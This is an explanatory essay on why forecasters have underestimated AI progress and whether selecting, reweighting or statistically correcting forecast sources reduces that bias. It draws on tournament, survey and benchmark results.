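# Choosing less biased sources of AI forecasts instead of correcting biased ones

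## The underestimation problem and the two remedies

A forecast of AI capability predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. It might give the score the best model will reach on a test, or the year a machine will first match some human achievement. Governments, companies and researchers plan around such forecasts, which are made with a wide range of methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and the extrapolation of past trends. It also warns that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check its methods against.

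Where outcomes are known, forecasters have mostly expected slower AI progress than occurred. Underestimation bias is this tendency to predict that AI will be less capable, or that a capability will arrive later, than turns out to be the case. However, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a 2021 study of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters there had expected more progress than occurred.

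Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad are a clear example of the more common error, underestimating AI progress. Contestants are pre-university students who attempt six problems worth 42 points in total, and about 8% of them win gold. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Olympiad coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria they use for students (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had asked participants when an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. Superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) gave a probability of 2.3% to the outcome that occurred, and experts on the subject gave it 8.6%, according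 to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups' forecasts were far too low, but the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who needs a forecast of the next milestone could therefore rely on the experts alone, or look for a market or trend line that errs less than either group. They could instead pool everyone's forecasts, measure how far the pool has undershot in the past, and raise its next forecast by that much, which helps only if the past error repeats. Switching sources helps only if some source is consistently less biased than the rest, and it leaves in place any shared bias, the part of the error common to all sources.

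### Making and resolving a forecast

Most capability questions ask for a score, a date or a yes/no probability. For a score, the organiser names a deadline and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The forecaster gives a best guess, usually with a range. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned several such forecasts. Forecasters had to predict the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any system by 30 June 2023, under rules that barred, among other things, training on the test questions (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the answer was 69.6%. The paper that reported this result also described a method that scored roughly ten points higher, but that score did not count because the method used training data the rules did not allow. The size of a forecaster's error can therefore depend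 on the detailed rules of the question.

The evidence on AI forecasts draws on seven benchmarks. The details of MATH and MMLU below come from the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Those of the other five come from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI.

| Benchmark | Tasks | An early best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Free-response problems from contests for strong high-school students | About 7% (January 2021) |
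| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects; guessing earns about 25% | 44% (September 2020) |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with answers a computer can check | 2%, then 24% with OpenAI's o3 model (around the end of 2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems in the Python language | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 (same period) |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% (same period) |
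| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% (same period) |
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems; 0 is the starting code, 1 a human expert baseline | About 0.6 (same period) |

Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

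Forecasters answer a date question by spreading probability over possible dates. On Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the community's median in early 2025 was April 2026, with a quarter of the probability before February 2025 and another quarter after March 2028. Date questions resolve once the event happens, so at any given time the resolved ones over-represent early arrivals. Measuring bias from those alone will exaggerate how much people underestimated progress.

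A yes/no question fixes the event and the deadline and leaves only the probability open, but it still has to be worded carefully. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put 8% on an AI winning Olympiad gold between 2022 and 2025, while fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put at least 16% on it. Yudkowsky had balked at the terms of an existing public challenge, which required the AI to be open source before the contest began. Under those terms, a prediction could fail even if the capability existed. Metaculus administrators mark a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened and annul it if one of its assumptions fails. They don't score it in either case.

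### Bias and inaccuracy

Signed error shows whether forecasters underestimated or overestimated progress. For a score, it is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that they underestimated progress. The median respondent to the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025. The result was 82%, a signed error of +20 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, an error of −7.1 points. For a date, signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error still means underestimation. A forecast of 2030 for something that arrives in 2025 has an error of +5 years. For a yes/no milestone, the outcome counts as 1 or 0, and the superforecasters' Olympiad error was 1 − 0.023, or +0.977.

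Accuracy is closeness to the outcome in either direction. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is never above zero for a yes/no question, and higher is better. On the Olympiad question the two groups' Brier scores come to 0.95 and 0.84, which look much alike. Their log scores are −3.77 for the superforecasters and −2.45 for the experts. The gap is wider because the log penalty grows without limit as the probability of the actual outcome nears zero.

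Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the chance of rolling a six. If the score were the probability given to the correct outcome, someone who knows the die is fair would average 0.72 by answering an honest 17% and 0.80 by answering 5%, so they would score better by exaggerating. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

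A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. A single surprise is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see events they give a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. A pattern of surprises is stronger evidence. Across the Olympiad and three language-model benchmarks in the same tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. But this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same surge in language models led to all four.

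A source can be accurate overall and still badly biased on AI. Suppose two sources each forecast the same ten events. Eight are political upheavals that don't happen, and two are AI milestones that do.

| | Political events | AI milestones | Mean Brier score | Mean signed error on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10% each | 30% each | 0.106 | +70 points |
| Source B | 30% each | 60% each | 0.104 | +40 points |

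The two sources have practically equal overall scores because Source A does worse on AI questions but better on politics. Their general track records therefore give almost no basis for choosing between them.

Something close to this happened in the 2022 tournament. On the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, even though superforecasters did so much worse on AI. But experts erred more than superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, because they expected too much progress. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. The only direct evidence of forecasters' bias on AI is therefore their record on AI questions.

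### The sources

A source is a type of forecaster or forecasting method whose forecasts can be used on their own. Sources differ in who takes part, what rewards participants receive and how an organiser combines many forecasts into one.

Organisers select domain experts whom they judge to know about AI or a field that AI may affect, but surveys often don't reward these experts for accuracy. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists incentives for accuracy among the features that distinguished the 2022 tournament from expert surveys. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates, and in some cases a reward for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. The second incentive was needed because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to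 pay a prize. The institute combined each group's answers by taking the median, which a few extreme forecasts can't change much.

Superforecasters worked under the same incentives but were selected differently. Hadshar defines them by their record on shorter-run questions in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that they are defined by measured accuracy and make up about 1.5% of people who had already volunteered to forecast. Most of that accuracy concerns geopolitics and economics over short periods, and Hadshar found limited evidence that it carries over to a technical field such as AI.

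In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar and sells for 30 cents, the market's probability is about 30%. Anyone with money, or with play money on some sites, can join. Traders forecast in the hope of profit, and their trades combine their forecasts into one price, since anyone who thinks the price is too low has a reason to buy, which raises it.

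Platform communities are the self-selected users of a forecasting site. On Metaculus they state probabilities directly instead of trading, and they compete for scores, rankings and sometimes cash. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus says crowds do well because individual biases tend to cancel "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", a condition that matters a great deal for AI. The 421 respondents in Epoch AI's analysis resemble such a community more than an expert panel. Most claimed some experience in AI, but they came through a newsletter and posts on X, and nobody selected them for expertise.

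Hypermind, which supplied the forecasts Steinhardt commissioned, does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It is a crowd platform that pays prizes for accuracy. Steinhardt called its participants superforecasters, but one of them, commenting on his post, called them traders and thought they were poorly informed about AI. That participant also recalled that an earlier version of the interface limited how wide a forecast could be, so the software may have caused some of Hypermind's overconfidence.

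Mechanical trend extrapolation has no participants to choose or reward. An analyst fits a curve to past results and extends it by a fixed rule, without judging each case. The institute included a simple version in its tournament for comparison, along with an even simpler rule that assumed nothing would change. The analyst still has to use judgment to choose the data and the curve. The survey respondents who reasoned from past rates of improvement on RE-Bench reached different forecasts because they extrapolated differently.

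### Selection, reweighting and correction

Choosing a less biased source can mean discarding the others, which is selection, or merely trusting them less. Steinhardt ranked forecasts of MATH and MMLU, placing Metaculus and himself at the top, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last. A reader who took the following year's forecast from Metaculus alone would have been practising selection, but on weak evidence. The ranking rested on only two benchmarks. The tournament's questions also concerned 2024 scores that did not yet exist, so Steinhardt judged its participants against a newer forecast from Metaculus, which was itself one of the sources being ranked.

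Reweighting keeps several sources and gives more weight to those expected to be less biased. Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky included a worked example. If the two had started with equal weight, an AI gold medal would have made Yudkowsky's weight twice Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. If no AI had won, Christiano's weight would have risen to only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's (92% divided by 84%). Christiano endorsed the rule in general but thought it reasonable to adjust much less in this case, because neither man had studied the question carefully. Applied to the tournament's two groups, the same rule would change equal weights to 79% for the experts and 21% for the superforecasters. If the experts then gave some new milestone 40% and the superforecasters 20%, the weighted average would be about 36% instead of 30%. No weighting could raise the average above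 40%, the higher of the two forecasts.

Metaculus has run an aggregate forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, that weights forecasters by past performance. It also "extremises" probabilities, moving them away from 50% to offset known human biases. If an AI milestone is given a probability below 50% and then happens, this adjustment will have made the forecast less accurate.

After-the-fact correction keeps the same pool of forecasters and shifts its forecast by an amount learned from its past errors. The survey that Epoch AI analysed included four benchmarks scored in percentages. The median forecast's errors, measured as result minus forecast, were +20 points for Cybench, +12.6 for OSWorld, +0.7 for FrontierMath and −7.1 for SWE-bench Verified. The average is about +6.6, so the simplest correction would add 6.6 points to each of the pool's next forecasts. Adding that amount to the same four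 forecasts would have made those for Cybench and OSWorld more accurate and the other two less accurate. The correction is also sensitive to individual results. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and with the older figure the correction would have been 5 points.

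## What theory says about selecting, reweighting and correcting

Whether adding 6.6 points to the survey pool's next forecasts would help depends on what caused its past errors. Forecasts may be too low because everyone who follows AI expects too little progress, because only one group does, because something unforeseen happens, or because of chance differences in who answered and what they had read. Selecting, reweighting and correcting each remove only some of these errors.

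### The four parts of an error

The signed error of one source on one question is a sum:

signed error = shared bias + source-specific bias + common surprise + noise.

The first two parts are averages over many questions. If three sources underestimate results by 8, 11 and 15 points on average, their shared bias is 8 points and their source-specific biases are 0, 3 and 7. The common surprise changes from question to question but affects every source equally. For example, an unexpected advance in training methods might push a benchmark result 5 points further above everyone's forecast. Noise is the part of an error unique to one source on one question. Surprises and noise can be positive or negative and average zero in the long run, since any lasting tendency would count as bias.

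One question isn't enough to tell these parts apart. Suppose the surprise is 5 points, and the noise is 6 points for the first source and 3 for the second. Both sources then miss by 19 points, although the first is less biased.

| Part of the error | Selecting the least biased source | Averaging all sources | Correcting the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | Remains | Remains | Disappears if stable |
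| Source-specific bias | Disappears | Becomes the average of the sources' biases | Disappears if stable |
| Common surprise | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Noise | Remains in full | Shrinks as sources are added | No further effect |

Reweighting falls between selection and averaging. With equal weights, the three sources above have an average bias of 11.3 points. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% reduce it to 9.6. As long as no weight is negative, the bias can't fall below 8, the bias that selection would leave.

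### When correction beats selection

The average squared error of a source's forecasts equals the square of its bias plus the variance of its errors. A source with a bias of 8 points, whose errors have a standard deviation of 12 points, has an average squared error of 64 + 144 = 208.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the pool's errors around its bias. It comes from common surprises and from whatever noise averaging hasn't removed. An analyst estimates the bias by taking the mean of the pool's errors on n past questions. If those errors are independent, the estimate has a variance of σ²/n. If the bias has also changed by Δ points since then, the correction misses by that amount too. Selection needs no estimate of the bias, but it leaves all of the best source's bias, b. Assuming the selected source varies about as much as the pool, the next question adds the same unpredictable σ² to both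 remedies. The difference lies in the extra squared error:

after correction: σ²/n + Δ²
after selection: b²

Correction wins when the first is smaller than the second.

Suppose every source has a bias of 8 points, σ is 12 and the analyst has five past questions. Selection leaves a squared bias of 8² = 64. Correction leaves 144/5 = 28.8 if the bias is stable. If the bias used to be 6 points higher or lower than it is now, correction leaves 28.8 + 36 = 64.8, slightly more than selection. If the bias instead starts at 8 and then changes, the direction of the change also matters, because selection leaves the new bias.

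| Bias on past questions | Bias on the next question | Left by selection | Left by correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 28.8 |
| 14 | 8 | 64 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 64.8 |
| 8 | 14 | 196 | 64.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 64.8 |

Correction therefore does the most harm when forecasters have already adjusted for their own bias. If they read that they have been too cautious about AI and raise their forecasts, an analyst who still adds the old correction will overshoot. If progress speeds up and forecasters don't raise their forecasts enough, the old correction will be too small but still much better than none.

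In this example, if the bias is stable, correction needs three past questions to be the better choice, since 144/3 = 48 is less than 64 and 144/2 = 72 is not. If the bias has moved by 6 points, correction needs six past questions. If it has moved by 8 points or more, no number is enough. Adding older questions can even make the correction worse, because their errors may reflect a bias that no longer exists.

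Correction improves accuracy less than the difference between 64 and 28.8 suggests, because the unpredictable 144 must be added to each. The square roots of the totals give typical errors of 14.4 points for selection and 13.1 for correction. The main effect of correction is that the forecasts are too high about as often as they are too low.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a single surge in language models can cause several errors at once, as in the 2022 tournament. If every pair of five past errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated bias is 86.4 instead of 28.8. Correction then does worse than selection even when the bias is stable, unless the same surge also affects the next question.

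An analyst who doubts the estimate can apply only part of it. In the stable case, adding half of the estimated bias leaves 4² + 28.8/4 = 23.2, less than the 28.8 left by the full correction, because halving the correction also halves its random error. If the bias has fallen from 8 to 2, half the correction leaves 11.2 instead of 64.8. Half the correction does worse if the bias has grown from 8 to 14, leaving 107.2 instead of 64.8.

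### Picking a winner from few questions

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows which source is least biased, which gives selection an unfair advantage. In practice, the analyst must estimate this from the same few past questions.

Suppose five sources are equally biased, and each has its own noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaged over four questions, each source's noise has a standard deviation of 10/√4 = 5 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The most bullish source will therefore look about 5.8 points less biased than a typical one by luck alone, even though it has no advantage on the next question. With 20 past questions, this apparent advantage shrinks to 2.6 points. Choosing among more sources increases it, to 9.3 points with 20 sources and four questions.

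Real differences are also easy to miss. If one of two such sources is truly 5 points less biased than the other, comparing them on four questions will rank them in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

Selection has one statistical advantage. When two sources answer the same questions, the surprises common to both cancel out of the comparison, but they don't cancel out of an estimate of a pool's bias. If surprises are large and noise is small, a short record can show which source is less biased well before it shows how biased the pool is.

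Dropping sources also brings back noise that averaging had removed. The average of five sources, each with a noise variance of 100, has a noise variance of 20. Relying on one source instead adds 80 to the squared error, more than the 64 from the bias in the earlier example. The increase is smaller if that source is itself the median of many people's forecasts, because the median already removes much of their individual noise.

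In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel. But in the next half-year, his forecast of economic growth ranked 34th and his inflation forecast ranked 32nd (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*).

### Bracketing

Averaging can reduce bias as well as noise, but only if the sources err on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Suppose two sources forecast a benchmark score, one at 60% and the other at 80%. If the actual score is 70%, each misses by 10 points and their average is exactly right. If it is 90%, they miss by 30 and 10 points, and their average misses by 20, which is the same as their average error and twice the error of the better source.

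Larrick and Soll proved that if two judges' estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging them always beats the average judge on measures such as mean absolute error, though not necessarily the better judge. Under squared error, averaging beats the average judge whenever the forecasts differ, because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. In the example with a result of 90%, averaging gives a squared error of 500 − 100 = 400, whereas choosing the second source would have given 100.

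Most people underestimate how much averaging forecasts reduces error. Mannes and colleagues described to 96 adults a committee of five people whose forecasts of film attendance missed by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on average. When asked how far the committee's average forecast would miss, 67 of the adults answered 30, the mean of the five errors. That answer is usually too high, because errors partly cancel when some members guess high and others guess low. It would be exactly right if all five always missed in the same direction.

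Forecasters of AI come close to that exception when they all underestimate progress. A pool of sources with biases of 8, 11 and 15 points doesn't bracket the truth on average, and adding more sources of the same kind won't change that. A source that errs the other way, as company leaders have tended to do, could help. Adding one with a bias of −20 points would reduce the pool's average bias to 3.5 points. But the result depends on the mixture, and adding a second source like it would make the pool overestimate progress.

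Forecasts can't bracket the outcome of a single yes/no question, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and every probability lies between the two. Both groups' forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal were too low, so any average of them was also too low.

### Select crowds

Averaging a few of the best forecasters is a compromise between trusting one and pooling everyone. Mannes and colleagues tested it on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made of six US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. In each round they ranked the forecasters on their record so far and averaged the current forecasts of the top two to ten. They divided the error of that average by the error of the average forecaster, so lower numbers are better.

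| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Single best forecaster in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Single best forecaster over all rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd, ranked on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, ranked on all rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Following the single best forecaster did worse than averaging everyone, however past accuracy was measured. Averaging a small crowd of top-ranked forecasters did about as well as averaging everyone, or somewhat better. For the economic forecasts, the top three from the last round were enough to beat the full average by a statistically significant margin. For the laboratory estimates, no small crowd chosen on the last round alone did so, and a crowd chosen on the whole record needed seven members.

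People tend to choose too few forecasters. In another of their experiments, 80 students earned money by choosing among 11 economists' forecasts of an interest rate over 24 half-year periods. Only 16 students did better than if they had always averaged all 11. Students who could choose a group most often picked two economists. Always using the last period's top two would have missed by 0.51 percentage points on average, compared with 0.48 for averaging all 11, 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for a group of six.

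These results favour selecting a group over selecting the top-ranked forecaster, but they are weak evidence that selection can remove a shared bias. The ranking used absolute error, which mixes bias with noise and ignores whether forecasts were too high or too low. The economists also answered similar questions every quarter for decades, whereas someone choosing among AI forecasters may have only a handful of results, many of them from the same year.

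### Weighting forecasters by their record

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed weighting forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's average forecast. A forecaster's contribution is the score of that average with them included minus its score without them, averaged over past questions. The method drops forecasters with negative contributions and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

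Suppose three people give an AI milestone probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, and it happens. The score for a yes/no question is 100 × (1 − Brier score), so the crowd's average of 30% earns 51. Without the third person, the average would have been 15% and the score 27.75, so that person's contribution is +23.25. The other two contribute −13 and −6.75. If this were the only question on record, contribution weighting would use only the third person's forecasts. The method rewards people who were right when the crowd was wrong, which is what someone looking for less biased AI forecasters wants. It also rewards people who were right by luck, so picking a winner from few questions is just as much of a problem here.

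Budescu and Chen first tested the method on 104 current events, using forecasts from the 420 volunteers on a forecasting site who had each answered at least ten questions. They set the weights for each event using all the other events.

| Method | Mean score (100 is perfect, 75 is always saying 50%) |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Equal weights for positive contributors only | 86.5 |
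| Equal weights for all 420 | 83.7 |
| Weights from own past scores, same number of people as the positive contributors | 80.1 |
| Weights from own past scores, all 420 | 77.4 |

Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen suggest this is because forecasters' answers are highly correlated, so nearly everyone scores well on some questions and badly on others. An individual's score then depends heavily on which questions they happened to answer. Most of the improvement from contribution weighting came from deciding whom to leave out, and a smaller part came from the exact weights.

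A test of whether skill lasts has to set the weights using only earlier events, so Budescu and Chen added 90 new events and updated the weights only as each one resolved. Contribution weighting still beat equal weights, by 87.9 to 83.6, and did better on 71 of the 90 events. On the 16 economic events, however, equal weights scored higher, by 83.7 to 78.6.

Their second study used professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth from 1999 to 2011. Contribution weights raised the inflation score from 57.9 to 61.0, and a simple average of the six best contributors reached 62.6. For growth, the weights raised the score only from 53.4 to 54.5, which is below the 57.2 that someone would have scored by giving all seven possible ranges the same probability. Weighting can't help much when nobody in the crowd knows much. Good contributors on one indicator were often poor on the other,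 and 41% of the forecasters made a positive contribution on only one. The Good Judgment Project similarly concluded from its own tests that contribution weighting works best when training or teamwork has given the crowd some expertise.

Weights also adjust slowly when conditions change. Budescu and Chen simulated 90 forecasters, a third of whom followed one clue, a third another clue and a third both. For a stretch of 20 events, only the first clue mattered, yet the forecasters who followed it alone made up just 40% of the positive contributors, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

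The risk analyst Roger Cooke instead weights experts by their results on a separate set of test questions, to which the organiser knows the answers and the experts don't. A fair test of the method must score it on other questions, since almost any weighting looks good on the questions used to fit it. According to Budescu and Chen, comparisons by Clemen in 2008 and by Lin and Cheng in 2009 generally found performance weights more accurate than both equal weights and the best single expert. Soll and Larrick objected in 2009 that such weights tend to concentrate on a few people. The resulting forecasts can be extreme, which does harm when the test questions differ from the real ones. Good test questions about AI are hard to write because experts who follow the field already know how past models scored.

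### How much of a forecast's error is bias

A track record of wrong forecasts might reflect bias, noise or a lack of knowledge, and each calls for a different remedy. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate the three. They give the example of forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The right answer is 25%. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 36%, which is bias. Someone who learns the result of the first toss will answer 0% or 50%, depending on the result, and that variation reflects information. Someone who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first will also answer 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

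The model represents all the evidence that bears on an event by a normally distributed number Z, and the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster has only an imperfect reading of it, R. The three components are then:

bias = mean(R) − mean(Z)
information = covariance(R, Z)
noise = variance(R) − covariance(R, Z)

The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would already have allowed for them. It also assumes that events are independent. It treats a common surprise as missing information that no forecaster could yet have known.

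Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical tournaments of 2011 to 2015, looking mainly at forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved. For untrained individuals, noise accounted for about half of the Brier score, bias for a third and missing information for a sixth. For trained teams, bias accounted for only about 17%. Training in probabilistic reasoning was meant to reduce bias but worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Of the interventions they studied, only teamwork clearly reduced bias.

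The researchers worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time, and most groups of forecasters gave them too much probability. A correction learned from these tournaments would therefore lower the probability of change, which would have pushed the forecasts of an AI gold medal even further from the truth. The tournament results also concern the last 60 days before a question was answered, whereas AI forecasts often look years ahead, with less information and more time for a bias to build up.

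### Recalibration and extremizing

Adding a fixed number of points doesn't work well for probabilities, since 97% plus 8 points is 105%. Recalibration avoids this by making the correction on a scale without limits. The probit scale replaces each probability by a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations. On it 50% is 0, 16% is about −1 and 2.3% is about −2. The recalibrated forecast is

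Φ(a + c × pool's average position),

where Φ turns a position back into a probability. The number a moves every forecast up or down, so it corrects bias. With a = 0.5 and c = 1, a forecast of 2.3% becomes 6.7%, one of 16% becomes 31% and one of 50% becomes 69%. The number c stretches forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1, and pulls them towards 50% if it is below 1. Stretching is the extremizing that Metaculus has used.

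*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compared recalibration with reweighting on the same tournament data. The fullest method kept only the most recent forecasts, gave more weight to people who had been accurate and updated often, and recalibrated the result. Recalibration produced essentially all of the reduction in bias, while the other two steps mostly reduced noise. This fits the theory, since recalibration, unlike reweighting, can move a forecast outside the range of its inputs. Recalibration alone did about as well as the more complex combinations.

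This is the best direct evidence that correction can remove bias that reweighting can't, but it has limits. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on each question after fitting it to all the others. The fit therefore used questions from after the test question as well as before it, so the test didn't show whether the bias was stable over time. Recalibration also added noise to forecasts made further ahead, perhaps because it fitted chance patterns. To reduce this, they suggest a statistical penalty that keeps a and c from moving too far, which works on the same principle as correcting for only half of an estimated bias. For superforecasters, a plain average did as well as any of these methods except shortly before a question resolved.

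Extremizing has two justifications. The first is that when the right answer is near either end of the scale, noise pulls the average of many forecasts too close to 50%. If the right answer is 2%, for example, random errors can raise a forecast by a lot but lower it by at most 2 points. Satopää and colleagues credit this point to Baron and colleagues' *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). They found that among untrained individuals, averaging improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise but worsened it by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. Averaging on the probit scale avoided nearly all of that 0.02 loss.

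The second justification is that forecasters may know different things. Suppose five people start from 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that makes an event twice as likely as not. Each says 67%, and so does their average. Someone who had all five pieces would put the odds at 32 to 1, or 97%. The combined forecast should therefore be further from 50% than the individual forecasts are.

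Extremizing away from 50% is correct in that example only because the starting point was 50%. Suppose two people start from a 5% chance of an AI milestone, and separate pieces of evidence lead each of them to 20%. Together their evidence supports about 54%, but extremizing away from 50% with c = 1.5 would lower their average from 20% to 10%. The formula treats any figure below 50% as evidence against the event, even though both people had raised their estimates.

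Extremizing reduced bias in the geopolitical tournaments because most of the events were unlikely and forecasters had overestimated their chances, so low probabilities needed to be lower. Where forecasters underestimate AI progress, low probabilities are already too low. With c = 1.5, extremizing lowers a forecast of 16% to 7%. If the milestone doesn't happen, the Brier score improves from 0.03 to less than 0.01. If it does happen, the score worsens from 0.71 to 0.87. The change improves the average score only if fewer than about 11% of such milestones happen, so it can do harm even when the true chance is well below 50%.

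A positive value of a can offset this, but not for every forecast. With a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, probabilities above 16% rise and those below it still fall. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% for an Olympiad gold medal would have dropped to 0.6%.

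## Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The best evidence that one source of forecasts is less biased than another comes from comparing their answers to the same questions at about the same time, because common surprises then affect both equally. The largest such comparison of experts and superforecasters is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### The tournament's AI questions

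The tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar reverses these two numbers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, but the organisers' breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80, with 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Participants worked in teams and later exchanged arguments with the other group. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

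By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these concerned the Olympiad and three language benchmarks, including QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the outcome AI achieved.

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
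| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a benchmark, the "achieved outcome" presumably means a score at least as high as the one AI reached, because the probability of any exact score would be close to zero. The experts' forecast for MATH is consistent with this. Their median was 80% and they gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%, so a score they gave AI a 21.4% chance of reaching would fall between 80% and 95%.

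If that is right, the figures should be compared with 50%, not 100%, because an unbiased forecaster will, on average, have given a 50% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one. By that standard, the QuALITY result hardly surprised the experts.

A calibrated group could also do this badly by luck. If the four results were independent, such a group would have about a 4% chance of averaging as low as the experts and about a 0.1% chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters. If the results always rose and fell together, they would count as one, and the chances would be about 25% and 10%. The actual chances are somewhere in between, because advances in language models helped with all four. The superforecasters' bias is therefore fairly well established, but the experts' bias is much less certain.

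The Olympiad question makes both groups look worse for another reason. It had an outcome by 2025 only because the gold medal came early. Without that question, the averages are 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters.

The expert figures may also come from very few people. According to Hadshar, five to nine AI experts answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have noticeably changed the expert median.

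### Why overall accuracy was the same

The experts did much better on the four AI questions, yet the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Even if the experts had beaten the superforecasters by one standard deviation on each AI question, their overall average would have improved by only 4/38, or 0.11 standard deviations. Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It's hard for any group to do much better than others on such questions, and simple rules did at least as well as individual participants.

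The experts also lost some of their lead on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million. As with hydrogen, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off.

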